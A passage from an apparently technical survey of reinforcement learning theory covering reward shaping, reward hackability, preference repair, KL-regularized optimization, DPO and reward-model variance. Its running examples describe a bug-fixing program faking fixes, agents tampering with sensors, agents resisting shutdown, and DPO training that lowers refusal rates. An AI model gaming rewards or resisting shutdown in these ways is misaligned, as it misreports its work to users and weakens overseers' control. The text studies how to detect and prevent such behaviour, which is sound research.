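When states share parameters but favour different actions, these weights determine which action the program learns. In another example from Nota and Thomas, the program makes two successive choices between actions a and b, using the same probability p of choosing a. In the first state, a earns 1 and b earns −1. In the second, a earns −2 followed by 100, and b earns 2 followed by −100. With γ = 0, only immediate rewards count, and the correct update uses only the first state, so it favours a. Without the factor, the first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The sum is negative,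 so the program learns to choose b every time, which gives the worst possible return whether or not later rewards count.

The result covers the expected update from the current policy. It doesn't directly cover TRPO or PPO, which hold a batch of data fixed while they optimize, so their objectives for that batch do have gradients. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice, and leave open why.

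## Which reward-design results survive without a table?

When states share parameters, a policy-gradient learner can still raise the average return J, but it may get worse in some states. A theorem about reward functions therefore carries over to neural networks if its proof compares only the average returns of policies. Theorems can fail for a network if they assume that training finds an exactly optimal policy or that the learner can choose the best action in each state separately.

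### Shaping shifts every return equally

Designers often add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning, but hand-picked bonuses can mislead the learner, as when a soccer agent earns reward for touching the ball. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recounts how Ng, Harada and Russell dealt with this problem in 1999. In their method, potential-based shaping, the designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds

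F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every transition from s to s′. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs:

Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term on the right vanishes as T grows. Every route from s₀ therefore collects the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), and an agent can't profit by going round in circles. Averaging over the starting states gives

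J_shaped(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

for every policy π. The last term does not depend on the policy, so shaping leaves the order of all policies unchanged. The best policy in any policy class stays the best, and the gradient of J with respect to a network's parameters is the same at every setting. The proof makes no assumption about how the learner represents its policy.

The cancellation depends on how episodes end. If an episode has a natural end, the final state needs a potential of zero. If training cuts episodes off after 100 steps, the term γ¹⁰⁰Φ(s₁₀₀) remains. At γ = 0.99, being in a state with a potential of 10 at the cut-off then adds about 3.7 to the return, which the program can gain by heading for such states.

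Since shaping leaves J's shape unchanged, it can't remove a bad local optimum or stop the two-state program from learning to game the reward on hard bugs. Shaping adds no new incentive to game the reward, but any incentive in the original reward remains.

Learners that fit values can still behave differently after shaping, because their targets change from Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Suppose the designer of the bug-fixing program uses the optimal values as the potential, 10 for easy sessions and 5 for hard ones. Now let the network use a single number for the value of fixing in both kinds of session, and a separate number for faking in each. Fitted to equal amounts of data from both, it produces these values:

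| | Fix, easy | Fake, easy | Fix, hard | Fake, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values, original reward | 10 | 9.2 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Fitted values, original reward | 7.5 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Optimal values, shaped reward | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Fitted values, shaped reward | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.3 |

The greedy policy fakes every easy bug under the original reward and fixes everything under the shaped reward. Shaping can also reverse this change, since adding the potential −V∗ to the shaped reward restores the original.

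A tabular learner would choose correctly with either reward, though it might learn faster with the second. When the potential is V∗, the shaped reward for an action equals its optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. Devidze proves that the gap between the best action and a worse one is then the same no matter how many steps ahead the learner looks. But a designer who knew V∗ would have little need to train a program, so in practice the potential is a guess.

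Shaping doesn't stop a linear learner from diverging either. In the linear update w ← w − η(Aw − b), shaping changes only b, the part that depends on the rewards. In the earlier example with values w and 2w, shaping changes the value at which w would stay constant, but each update at the first state still moves w 8% further from that value.

### When can a proxy reward mislead?

Potential-based shaping keeps the ranking of policies exactly the same. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a weaker condition holds between the reward that a program is trained on, the proxy, and the true reward that the designer cares about. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

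J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return. Two policies may still have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

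The first of these proxies becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions can be unhackable on the full set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. An open set contains some policy together with every policy produced by small enough changes to its action probabilities, in all states and in any combination.

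A table can make all those small changes. The theorem still applies when the table is limited to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because these sets also contain open sets. The theorem holds because returns are linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards are not equivalent, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other.

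If a network has too few parameters, the policies it can represent don't contain an open set, so the theorem doesn't apply. With 2¹⁰⁰ states and four actions, describing a policy takes three probabilities per state, or about 4 × 10³⁰ numbers. A network with 6,724 parameters can represent at most a 6,724-dimensional subset of these policies, and most small changes to a policy would produce one it can't represent. A proxy that would be hackable for a table may therefore be unhackable for the network.

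To see this, return to the two-state program in which 90% of bugs are easy, and let it use the same probability p of an honest fix in both states. The true reward is 1 for an honest fix and 0 for gaming. A badly designed proxy pays correctly for easy bugs, but for hard ones it pays 2 for gaming and 0 for honesty. The two returns are

J_true = p and J_proxy = 0.9p + 0.1 × 2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

Both rise with p, so training on the bad proxy makes the program honest everywhere, whereas a table would learn to game every hard bug. Parameter sharing can therefore invalidate tabular warnings about a reward as well as tabular guarantees.

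A designer shouldn't count on this with a larger network. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the proxy and true returns with respect to the network's parameters. If neither is zero and they do not point in exactly the same direction, a small step along

v = g₁/‖g₁‖ − g₂/‖g₂‖

raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. With one parameter, two gradients of the same sign always point the same way. With thousands, exact agreement at every setting would be a remarkable coincidence. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a gradient argument of this kind to give a new proof of the theorem for open sets.

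However, hackability is weak evidence that training will go wrong. Training on the proxy follows g₁ rather than v, and a small step along g₁ lowers the true return only if the dot product of the two gradients, g₁·g₂, is negative. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path of training, and they acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if the only disagreement involves a policy with a high true return and a low proxy return that training would never find.

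### Finite sets of policies

The second main theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite problem. In its original form, it required only two policies that differ in how often they visit states and take actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this is not enough. With just two policies, a second reward can only rank them as the first does, which makes the rewards equivalent; rank them the opposite way, which makes the rewards hackable; or rate them equally, which makes the second reward constant on the set.

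The corrected theorem requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. For any reward function, there is then another that is unhackable with respect to it, doesn't value all the policies equally, and ranks them differently from the first. The proof changes the first reward continuously into its negative. Along the way, two policies that it ranked differently must become equal. The reward at the first such moment has created a tie without reversing any pair. If the visit counts lie on a line, that first tie makes all the policies equal, but otherwise one can choose a path that avoids this.

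The theorem technically covers networks on real computers, because a network with 6,724 parameters of 32 bits each has a finite number of settings, at most 2²¹⁵¹⁶⁸. But the guaranteed proxy may differ from the true reward only by treating two almost identical policies as equal, which doesn't help a designer who wants a much simpler reward. Even small problems may leave little room to simplify. In a problem with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found that 12 of the 24 possible orderings of the four deterministic policies could come from some reward function. In each of these 12, only one pair of policies could be tied without making all four equal.

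### Approximate agreement

An approximate version of unhackability holds for every policy class. Suppose the proxy reward is within ρ of the true reward for every state and action. The two returns of any policy then differ by at most B = ρ/(1 − γ). If a change from π to π′ doesn't lower the proxy return,

J_true(π′) ≥ J_proxy(π′) − B ≥ J_proxy(π) − B ≥ J_true(π) − 2B

With ρ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, raising the proxy return can lower the true return by at most 0.2. The argument applies to both tables and networks, but it requires a proxy that is accurate everywhere. If a proxy gives a reward of 1 to a gaming action whose true reward is 0, then ρ = 1 and the limit becomes 20, which exceeds the range of possible returns.

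Training in an inaccurate simulator leads to a similar problem, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls model exploitation. One policy looks better in the simulator and another is better in reality. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the largest error in the simulator's transition probabilities, measured as the amount of probability it assigns to the wrong next states. The paper proves that the simulator and reality cannot each prefer a different policy by more than ε as long as

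1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/m) ]

For ε = 1, the right-hand side is 1 + 1/√m. The simulator may then misplace up to 1.2% of the probability at γ = 0.9, but only about 0.01% at γ = 0.99. This theorem also covers every set of policies. Without the allowance ε, the result for open sets is as negative for simulators as for rewards, and the corrected theorem for rewards has no counterpart, because on some finite sets every pair of simulators is equivalent.

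### Repairing a reward with human preferences

A ranking result covers whatever policy training produces, while other guarantees cover only the policy that is best under the designed reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which learns a correction to a flawed proxy reward. PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and collects trajectories (records of states and actions) from this policy and from a supplied reference policy. A person compares trajectories from the two. PBRR then fits a correction that makes the reward agree with these preferences, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and trains again.

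The central theorem applies when retraining on the repaired reward returns the same policy as before. If that policy is optimal for the repaired reward, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The theorem assumes that the preferences contain no mistakes and depend on regret, meaning how much worse a trajectory's actions are than the best actions. It also assumes that the person compares every trajectory of one policy with every trajectory of the other, and that the repaired reward is consistent with all the answers.

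The new policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so its trajectories have zero regret under that reward and none of the reference policy's trajectories can rank above them. The repaired reward matches the person's preferences, so the person doesn't prefer any of the reference trajectories either. The new policy's true regret is therefore no higher than the reference policy's in any comparison. By the performance-difference lemma, a policy's average regret equals its shortfall from the optimal return, so the new policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's.

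A network can come very close to the optimum under the repaired reward and still lose the guarantee. Suppose each policy produces only one trajectory. Under the repaired reward, the reference trajectory has a regret of 0 and the trained policy's has a regret of 0.01. Under the true reward, the regrets are 0 and 10. The repaired reward ranks the two trajectories correctly, so it is consistent with every preference and PBRR has nothing to correct. If further training fails to remove the 0.01 regret, the policy stays 10 below the reference under the true reward. Preferences record which trajectory is better but not by how much, so a small regret under the repaired reward does not limit the regret under the true reward.

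Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, in practice, they train a policy without a guarantee of finding an optimal one. Their experiments also used noisy preferences based on return, whereas the theorem assumes noiseless preferences based on regret. The experiments are therefore evidence for the method but don't test the theorem.

PBRR matched or beat every method it was compared with, over three runs each, in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control, and in a small grid world. Its policies also outperformed the reference policy in all four environments. With longer optimization of the repaired reward, performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation. The earlier success there seems to have depended partly on training stopping before the policy could exploit the remaining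 errors in the reward.

Two further theorems bound the regret that a variant of PBRR accumulates over T rounds by a multiple of √T. When the transition probabilities are unknown, one term in the bound is proportional to the number of states, so the bound is useless with 2¹⁰⁰ states. When they are known, the bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but the variant must track every policy that might still be optimal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this tracking intractable for complex reward functions and left it out of their experiments.

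### Rewards that preserve only the best policy

Potential-based shaping usually puts a bonus on almost every transition, which makes the reward hard for a person to read. Devidze's alternative, ExpRD, places rewards only on the goal states and a limited number of others. It chooses them so that good actions bring reward early, while ensuring that every policy optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the original. ExpRD enforces this with a separate constraint for each state and suboptimal action. The best action's value must exceed the suboptimal action's by at least the smallest gap between the best action and any suboptimal one in that state under the original reward.

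A tabular learner that reaches the optimum of such a reward has also reached the optimum of the original. But if a network can't represent an optimal policy, the best policy it can represent under the new reward may not be the best under the original. In the original bug example, fixing earns 0.8 more than faking in an easy session and 0.3 more in a hard one. Suppose the designer raises the reward for fixing a hard bug from 0.5 to 3.2. The gap in hard sessions grows to 3, so the new reward satisfies the constraint in both states, and fixing everything is still optimal.

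Suppose we train a program that, because of parameter sharing, can fix one kind of bug only if it fakes fixes for the other. Suppose also that half of all sessions are easy.

| Policy | Return, original reward | Return, new reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fix easy bugs, fake hard ones | 6 | 6 |
| Fake easy bugs, fix hard ones | 3.5 | 17 |

The new reward reverses the ranking of the two policies the program can learn, so choosing the one that scores higher under the new reward lowers true return by 2.5. Potential-based shaping could not have caused this reversal, because it preserves the ranking of all policies. Devidze's condition allows the reversal because it preserves only the top of the ranking.

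Finding the rewards also requires a table, because the optimization has one variable for each state-action pair. Devidze therefore extends the method to large problems by grouping states.

### What does a nearly optimal return imply?

Even if training doesn't reach the optimum, a nearly optimal average return limits how often a program can game the reward. Consider a task that ends after one action, and let d(s) be the share of tasks that begin in state s. Suppose gaming in s earns at least Δ less than the best action there. If the program games with probability π(game|s), this alone lowers its average return by at least d(s)Δπ(game|s). Losses in other states can only add to this. So if the return is within ε of the best possible,

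π(game|s) ≤ ε/(d(s)Δ)

For ε = 0.001 and Δ = 1, the limit depends heavily on how common the state is:

| Share of tasks in the state | Highest possible probability of gaming there |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% or less | no limit |

Adding up the losses over all states shows that the program games at most one task in a thousand overall. But it could still game every task in a state that makes up 0.01% of training. If it does, and that state later makes up 10% of the tasks in use, the program will game at least 10% of them.

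For longer tasks, the performance-difference lemma gives the same bound multiplied by 1 − γ, where Δ is now the loss in optimal action value and d(s) is the discounted share of time that the trained policy spends in s. The bound can be exact, as it is for the earlier program that faked every hard bug when these made up 1% of sessions. Its return was 0.03 below the optimum and each fake lowered the optimal action value by 0.3, so with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.1 × 0.03/(0.01 × 0.3) = 1.

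The bound requires the return to be close to the best return of any policy, not just the best the network can represent. In the two-state program with opposite logits, J could only approach 0.9, while full honesty would earn 1, so ε is at least 0.1. Since 10% of bugs were hard, the bound does not rule out gaming all of them, and the program learned to game almost all of them.

A designer can tighten the bound by including more of the rare state in training. Raising its share from 0.01% to 10% lowers the bound to 1%, if training still gets within 0.001 of the optimum. Increasing the penalty for gaming a thousandfold would give the same bound under the same condition. But each instance of gaming would then reduce the reward by a thousand times as much, so the network would have to game far less often to stay within 0.001.

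A designer who tests the state directly doesn't need to know ε. If a program games none of 300 independent tests in that state, the designer can say with 95% confidence that it games less than 1% of the time there, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. This works only for rare states the designer has thought of and can recreate.

### Rewards that call for random choices

Near-optimality is even less informative when the best policy has to choose at random. One reward that requires this comes from work on the shutdown problem, which is how to design agents that pursue their goals competently but do not resist being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences, it will reliably do so if it prefers what it expects to happen with the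 button unpressed.

Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) is meant to train agents that lack such a preference. The agent goes through a series of short episodes and can influence how long each one lasts. It earns less for an episode if it chose the same length in earlier ones. The designer wants the agent to pursue its goal well at every length while choosing between lengths at random.

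A simplified version with two episodes shows what this asks of the learner. In each episode, the program chooses a short or a long run. The first choice earns 1. The second earns 1 if it differs from the first and 0.9 if it is the same. The program can't see its first choice, since otherwise it would simply alternate. If it chooses the long run with probability p, its expected total is

1.9 + 0.2p(1 − p)

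The reward is highest at p = ½, where it equals 1.95. Moving p away from ½ by x lowers the reward by only 0.2x², so it is nearly flat around the optimum. The return stays within 0.001 of the best for any p between 43% and 57%. If the situation makes up 10% of training, that range widens to 28–72%, and if it makes up 2% or less, the program can choose the same length every time and still be within 0.001 of the best.

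With a table, the program can reach p = ½ in every situation separately. Suppose its logit for choosing the long run is θ in a situation that makes up 90% of training and θ + 1 in another that makes up the rest. No θ gives even odds in both. The highest average return comes at θ ≈ −0.08, where the program chooses the long run 48% of the time in the common situation and 72% of the time in the rare one. A larger network could represent even odds in both, but correcting the rare situation would raise the average return only slightly.

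Thorstad raises a different objection, that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance too much. That reduction would remain even if training reached the optimum exactly.

### A guarantee that includes the estimation error

Guarantees that depend on an exact optimum don't account for the learner's errors. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) includes an error term in its guarantee. Its method, MCVL, checks new experience before an off-policy learner trains on it. When a transition has an unexpected reward, MCVL makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the transition in its replay buffer and one without it. It then estimates the return of both resulting policies and keeps the transition only if including it doesn't lower the estimate.

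The estimate comes from a learned reward model for the first n steps and a learned value function for later steps. Both are first trained on transitions that contain no gaming, and they stay fixed during the comparison. If a transition gives a large reward for tampering with a sensor, the copy that learns from it will start to tamper. The reward model has not yet learned that tampering is rewarded, so it gives this copy a lower score, and MCVL discards the transition.

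Suppose the estimated returns of the policies trained with and without the transition each differ from the true returns by at most ε. If MCVL keeps the transition, the policy trained with it has a true return at most 2ε below that of the policy trained without it, because each estimate can be wrong by ε, as with an approximately correct proxy. For the same reason, MCVL never rejects a transition that would have raised the true return by more than 2ε.

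The proof doesn't mention a table, a policy class or an optimal policy. It needs accurate average returns for two particular policies, which is a much weaker requirement than accurate values in every state. But Opryshko and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a small ε. If the reward model is wrong by at most ε_R and the value function by at most ε_Q, and the simulated runs are otherwise exact, then

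ε ≤ ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q

With γ = 0.99 and n = 100, this is about 63ε_R + 0.37ε_Q. A reward model that is wrong by 0.01 can add 0.63 to ε, and twice that to the possible loss. Opryshko and colleagues expect the actual errors to be smaller because the same networks score both policies, so many of their errors cancel.

The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If ε = 0.01, a thousand accepted transitions could each cause a loss of up to 0.02, for a total of up to 20. The guarantee also compares two policies that share all their other training data, so if learning from easy bugs makes a network worse at hard ones, both policies get worse and the comparison won't show it. To save computation, MCVL also accepts transitions without a check when their reward is close to the model's prediction, and the theorem doesn't cover these.

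Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated control tasks, running each ten times. Every task had a way to game the reward, which they had either added or kept. In one, a robot arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding still in a small region for 15 frames. Ordinary learners exploited these flaws, while MCVL ended up performing comparably to a learner trained on the true reward, as measured by that reward.

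Most of these tests scored the policies using the environment's true transitions, which a designer may not have. In a grid world where the agent waters tomatoes, stepping on a bucket makes every tomato appear watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only when given a transition model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

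## What happens when the learner is a language model?

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) describes this as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the network is the policy. Each action adds its token to the state. The reward usually comes at the end, for example when a bug fix passes its tests.

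Almost no state recurs when the learner is a language model. Current models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, so a single prompt has over 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token continuations. A table with an entry for each continuation would keep its starting values almost everywhere. Nearly everything the model learns about a new text therefore comes through shared parameters.

Many analyses treat the whole answer as one action, so the prompt is the only state. Parameter sharing then links different answers within a prompt as well as different prompts. The earlier bug examples couldn't show this effect because they had only two actions per state.

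### Which earlier failures remain?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method for training language models to reason, does not learn a value function. It samples several answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the first has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have −0.58.

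These advantages come from rewards the answers received, without bootstrapping, so the runaway growth in Baird's star can't occur. Methods that train a value network alongside the policy, as PPO usually does, keep some of that risk.

Training can still break down. When Melo and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than usual, GRPO's policy collapsed. Implementations normally avoid this by using learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ or less and thousands of sampled answers per update. Melo and colleagues estimate how sharply each sample would shift the objective and the policy, then leave out the samples that contribute most to abrupt shifts. Their method rejected fewer than 8% of tokens, remained stable at the aggressive settings, and was up to 30 times as sample-efficient as GRPO at normal settings. They also prove monotonic improvement,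 but only in average return.

Interference between contexts also remains, because the kernel formula applies to any network. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) derives a similar formula for the answers to a single prompt. In its simple model, each answer has a fixed feature vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector and the parameters. A bad answer can then gain probability because its features resemble those of a good one.

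### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training usually penalizes the model for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a single prompt, the objective is

E_π[ r(y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π∗(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

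Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π∗(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π∗)

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so π∗ is the unique best policy.

The penalty alone can cause the optimal policy π∗ to keep gaming. Suppose an honest fix earns 1, gaming earns 0, and the reference policy is honest 10% of the time. The odds of an honest fix under π∗ are e^(1/β) times the odds under the reference policy. At β = 0.5, this factor is 7.4, which makes π∗ honest 45% of the time. Even a tabular policy trained to the exact optimum would therefore game more than half the bugs. At β = 0.1, it would game only 0.04% of them. The dominance argument fails at β = 0.5 because it ignores the penalty in the objective.

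A table can match π∗ separately on each of many prompts. If a network's policy class doesn't contain π∗, the network can at best minimize the average KL(π‖π∗) over the training prompts. Common prompts outweigh rare ones in this average, as they do in J.

### Learning from preferences without a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, and then train the language model on that reward with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines the stages. Both methods commonly assume that a person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)). The formula for π∗ gives this difference in rewards without Z, which is the same for both answers:

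r(y) − r(y′) = β log[π∗(y)/π_ref(y)] − β log[π∗(y′)/π_ref(y′)]

DPO puts the network's own policy π_θ in place of π∗ and adjusts θ until the predicted preferences fit the data. This needs no reward model and no sampling during training. But the formula holds only for π∗, so DPO assumes that some setting of θ produces π∗ on every prompt, which is always true when the policy is a table.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 the answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1.

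DPO's implied rewards are βθ for A, −βθ for B and 0 for C, so it can't rank A above C without ranking B below both. If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets βθ to about 1. With β = 10, B, the best answer, becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls to 0.968. RLHF with the correct reward moves θ the other way and raises the average to about 1.017.

The data in this example are sound, and DPO fits them as well as the policy class allows. The direction DPO moves depends on the mix of comparisons, and in this example it moves the wrong way once comparisons of A with C are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two pairings.

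Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives each answer in the data an extra adjustable number to absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. They trained models on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a different benchmark. Relative to the starting model, DPO raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by 14% and AuxDPO raised it by 32%. For Qwen3-0.6B, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. Their theory covers only small departures from the reference policy, so it may not fully explain these gains.

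RLHF can do worse than DPO when its reward model is too small. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods with unlimited data and exact optimization. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy class lacks π∗, RLHF finds the best policy in the class. DPO may not, even with fresh comparisons collected from the current policy. If the policy class contains π∗ but the reward model is too small to represent the true reward, DPO finds π∗ and RLHF may not. Reward models can be much smaller than the policies they train, and Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy.

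### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on how the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers changes. If the preferred answer falls from 50% to 30% and the rejected one from 40% to 5%, the loss decreases, even though other answers now have 65% of the probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls such a fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement".

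A small DPO step on one prompt can't cause this in a table. It raises the preferred answer's logit by some amount c, lowers the rejected answer's logit by c, and leaves the other logits alone. The log-probability of the preferred answer then changes by about

c [ 1 − π(preferred) + π(rejected) ]

which is always positive.

In a language model, a token's logit is the dot product of the token's vector and a hidden vector the network computes from the text. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which raises the logit of any token whose vector points that way.

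Suppose the vectors are (−3, 1) for "No", (−4, −1) for "Never" and (3, 1) for "Yes", with the first coordinate measuring agreement. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector along (1, 2), the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The logits change in proportion to −1 for "No", −6 for "Never" and +5 for "Yes". The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most, because the subtraction cancels most of the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share.

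Razin and colleagues found this pattern in real models, even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Displacement can also be harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but much of it went to variants such as "yes".

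Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests. The models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the prompts both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The researchers scored each pair by how similar its answers' hidden vectors were. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers by this measure prevented the drop, which supports their explanation.

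### Which answers gain probability?

An answer can be optimal and still gain almost no probability during training. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient of a prompt's expected reward is at most

6Lκ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the answer's length in tokens and κ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits. If nearly every answer the model would give to a prompt earns the same low reward, that prompt contributes almost nothing to the update.

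A table has this problem too. In the two-state program, the slope σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) equaled the variance of a reward that is 1 for honesty and 0 for gaming. In a network, though, updates for other prompts can still change the answers to such a prompt. Optimizers that rescale the whole batch's gradient don't help, because that prompt's share of the gradient stays small.

Razin and colleagues found many such prompts in three of the seven data sets in a text-generation benchmark. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering data set, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and how much its average reward changed was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training on correct answers. A little supervised training before reinforcement learning often helped. On some data sets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it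 reached after supervised training on all of them.

Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly, which doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a language model gives an honest fix about half the time, a faked fix about half the time, and very rarely one of 100 nonsense answers. One reward model scores the honest fix 0.01, the faked fix 0 and the nonsense answers between −1 and −0.95, all in the right order. Another scores the honest fix 0.9 and the faked fix −0.9, but puts the nonsense answers in exactly the reverse of their correct order. The second reward model's accuracy is 4%, yet at the start of training it pushes the language model towards the honest fix 180 times as strongly as the first does.

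Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems about this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. The first shows that, for any network that produces text token by token, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −⅓, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The second shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost wholly inaccurate one. They prove this only for tabular policies, because showing that training with the inaccurate model is fast requires a guarantee of efficient learning. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with the theory, and in some, training on a proxy reward with higher variance led to better results than training on the true reward.

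Even when the reward is correct and varies plenty, training can at first favour the wrong answer. Suppose that on hard bugs an honest fix earns 0.5, a fake earns 0.2 and a failed attempt earns 0. The model starts out fixing 0.1% of these bugs and faking 20%, with the rest of its probability spread thinly over many failures. The average reward is 0.0405. With a tabular policy, each logit grows in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage, which is 0.00046 for fixing and 0.0319 for faking. The logit for faking grows about 69 times as fast, and the probability of fixing falls at first.

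Shang and colleagues prove that such a mediocre answer can delay training arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their theorem assumes that the answers' feature vectors are orthogonal, so each logit moves independently, as in a table. They also show that when answers share parameters, the model may never reach the best answer if its feature vector and the mediocre answer's have a negative dot product.

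This changes which errors in a reward matter. Shang and colleagues sort them as follows:

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| Wrong score, but below the current average reward | benign |
| Wrong score for an answer that is very unlikely at the start | benign |
| Low score for a mediocre answer that is more likely than the best one | can be beneficial |
| Middling score for a bad answer that is more likely than the best one | harmful, because training may stall there |
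| Higher score for a bad answer than for the best one | harmful, because the model may learn to game the reward |

Unhackability misses these effects because it compares only how two rewards rank policies. But the "benign" label for unlikely answers also has limits, because in the theorem behind it, the allowed starting probability shrinks exponentially with training time T. For feature vectors of length 1 and an error of 2 in the score, the theorem requires a starting probability below about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at T = 1 and 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at T = 2 to keep the policy within 0.01 of the one trained on the true reward. A rare way to game the reward may therefore matter after long training.

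Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could lead it to learn both. On some pairs of constraints, however, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. The categories also improved predictions of which reward model would train a language model best, but the correlations remained below 0.4.

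### Imitating only the successes

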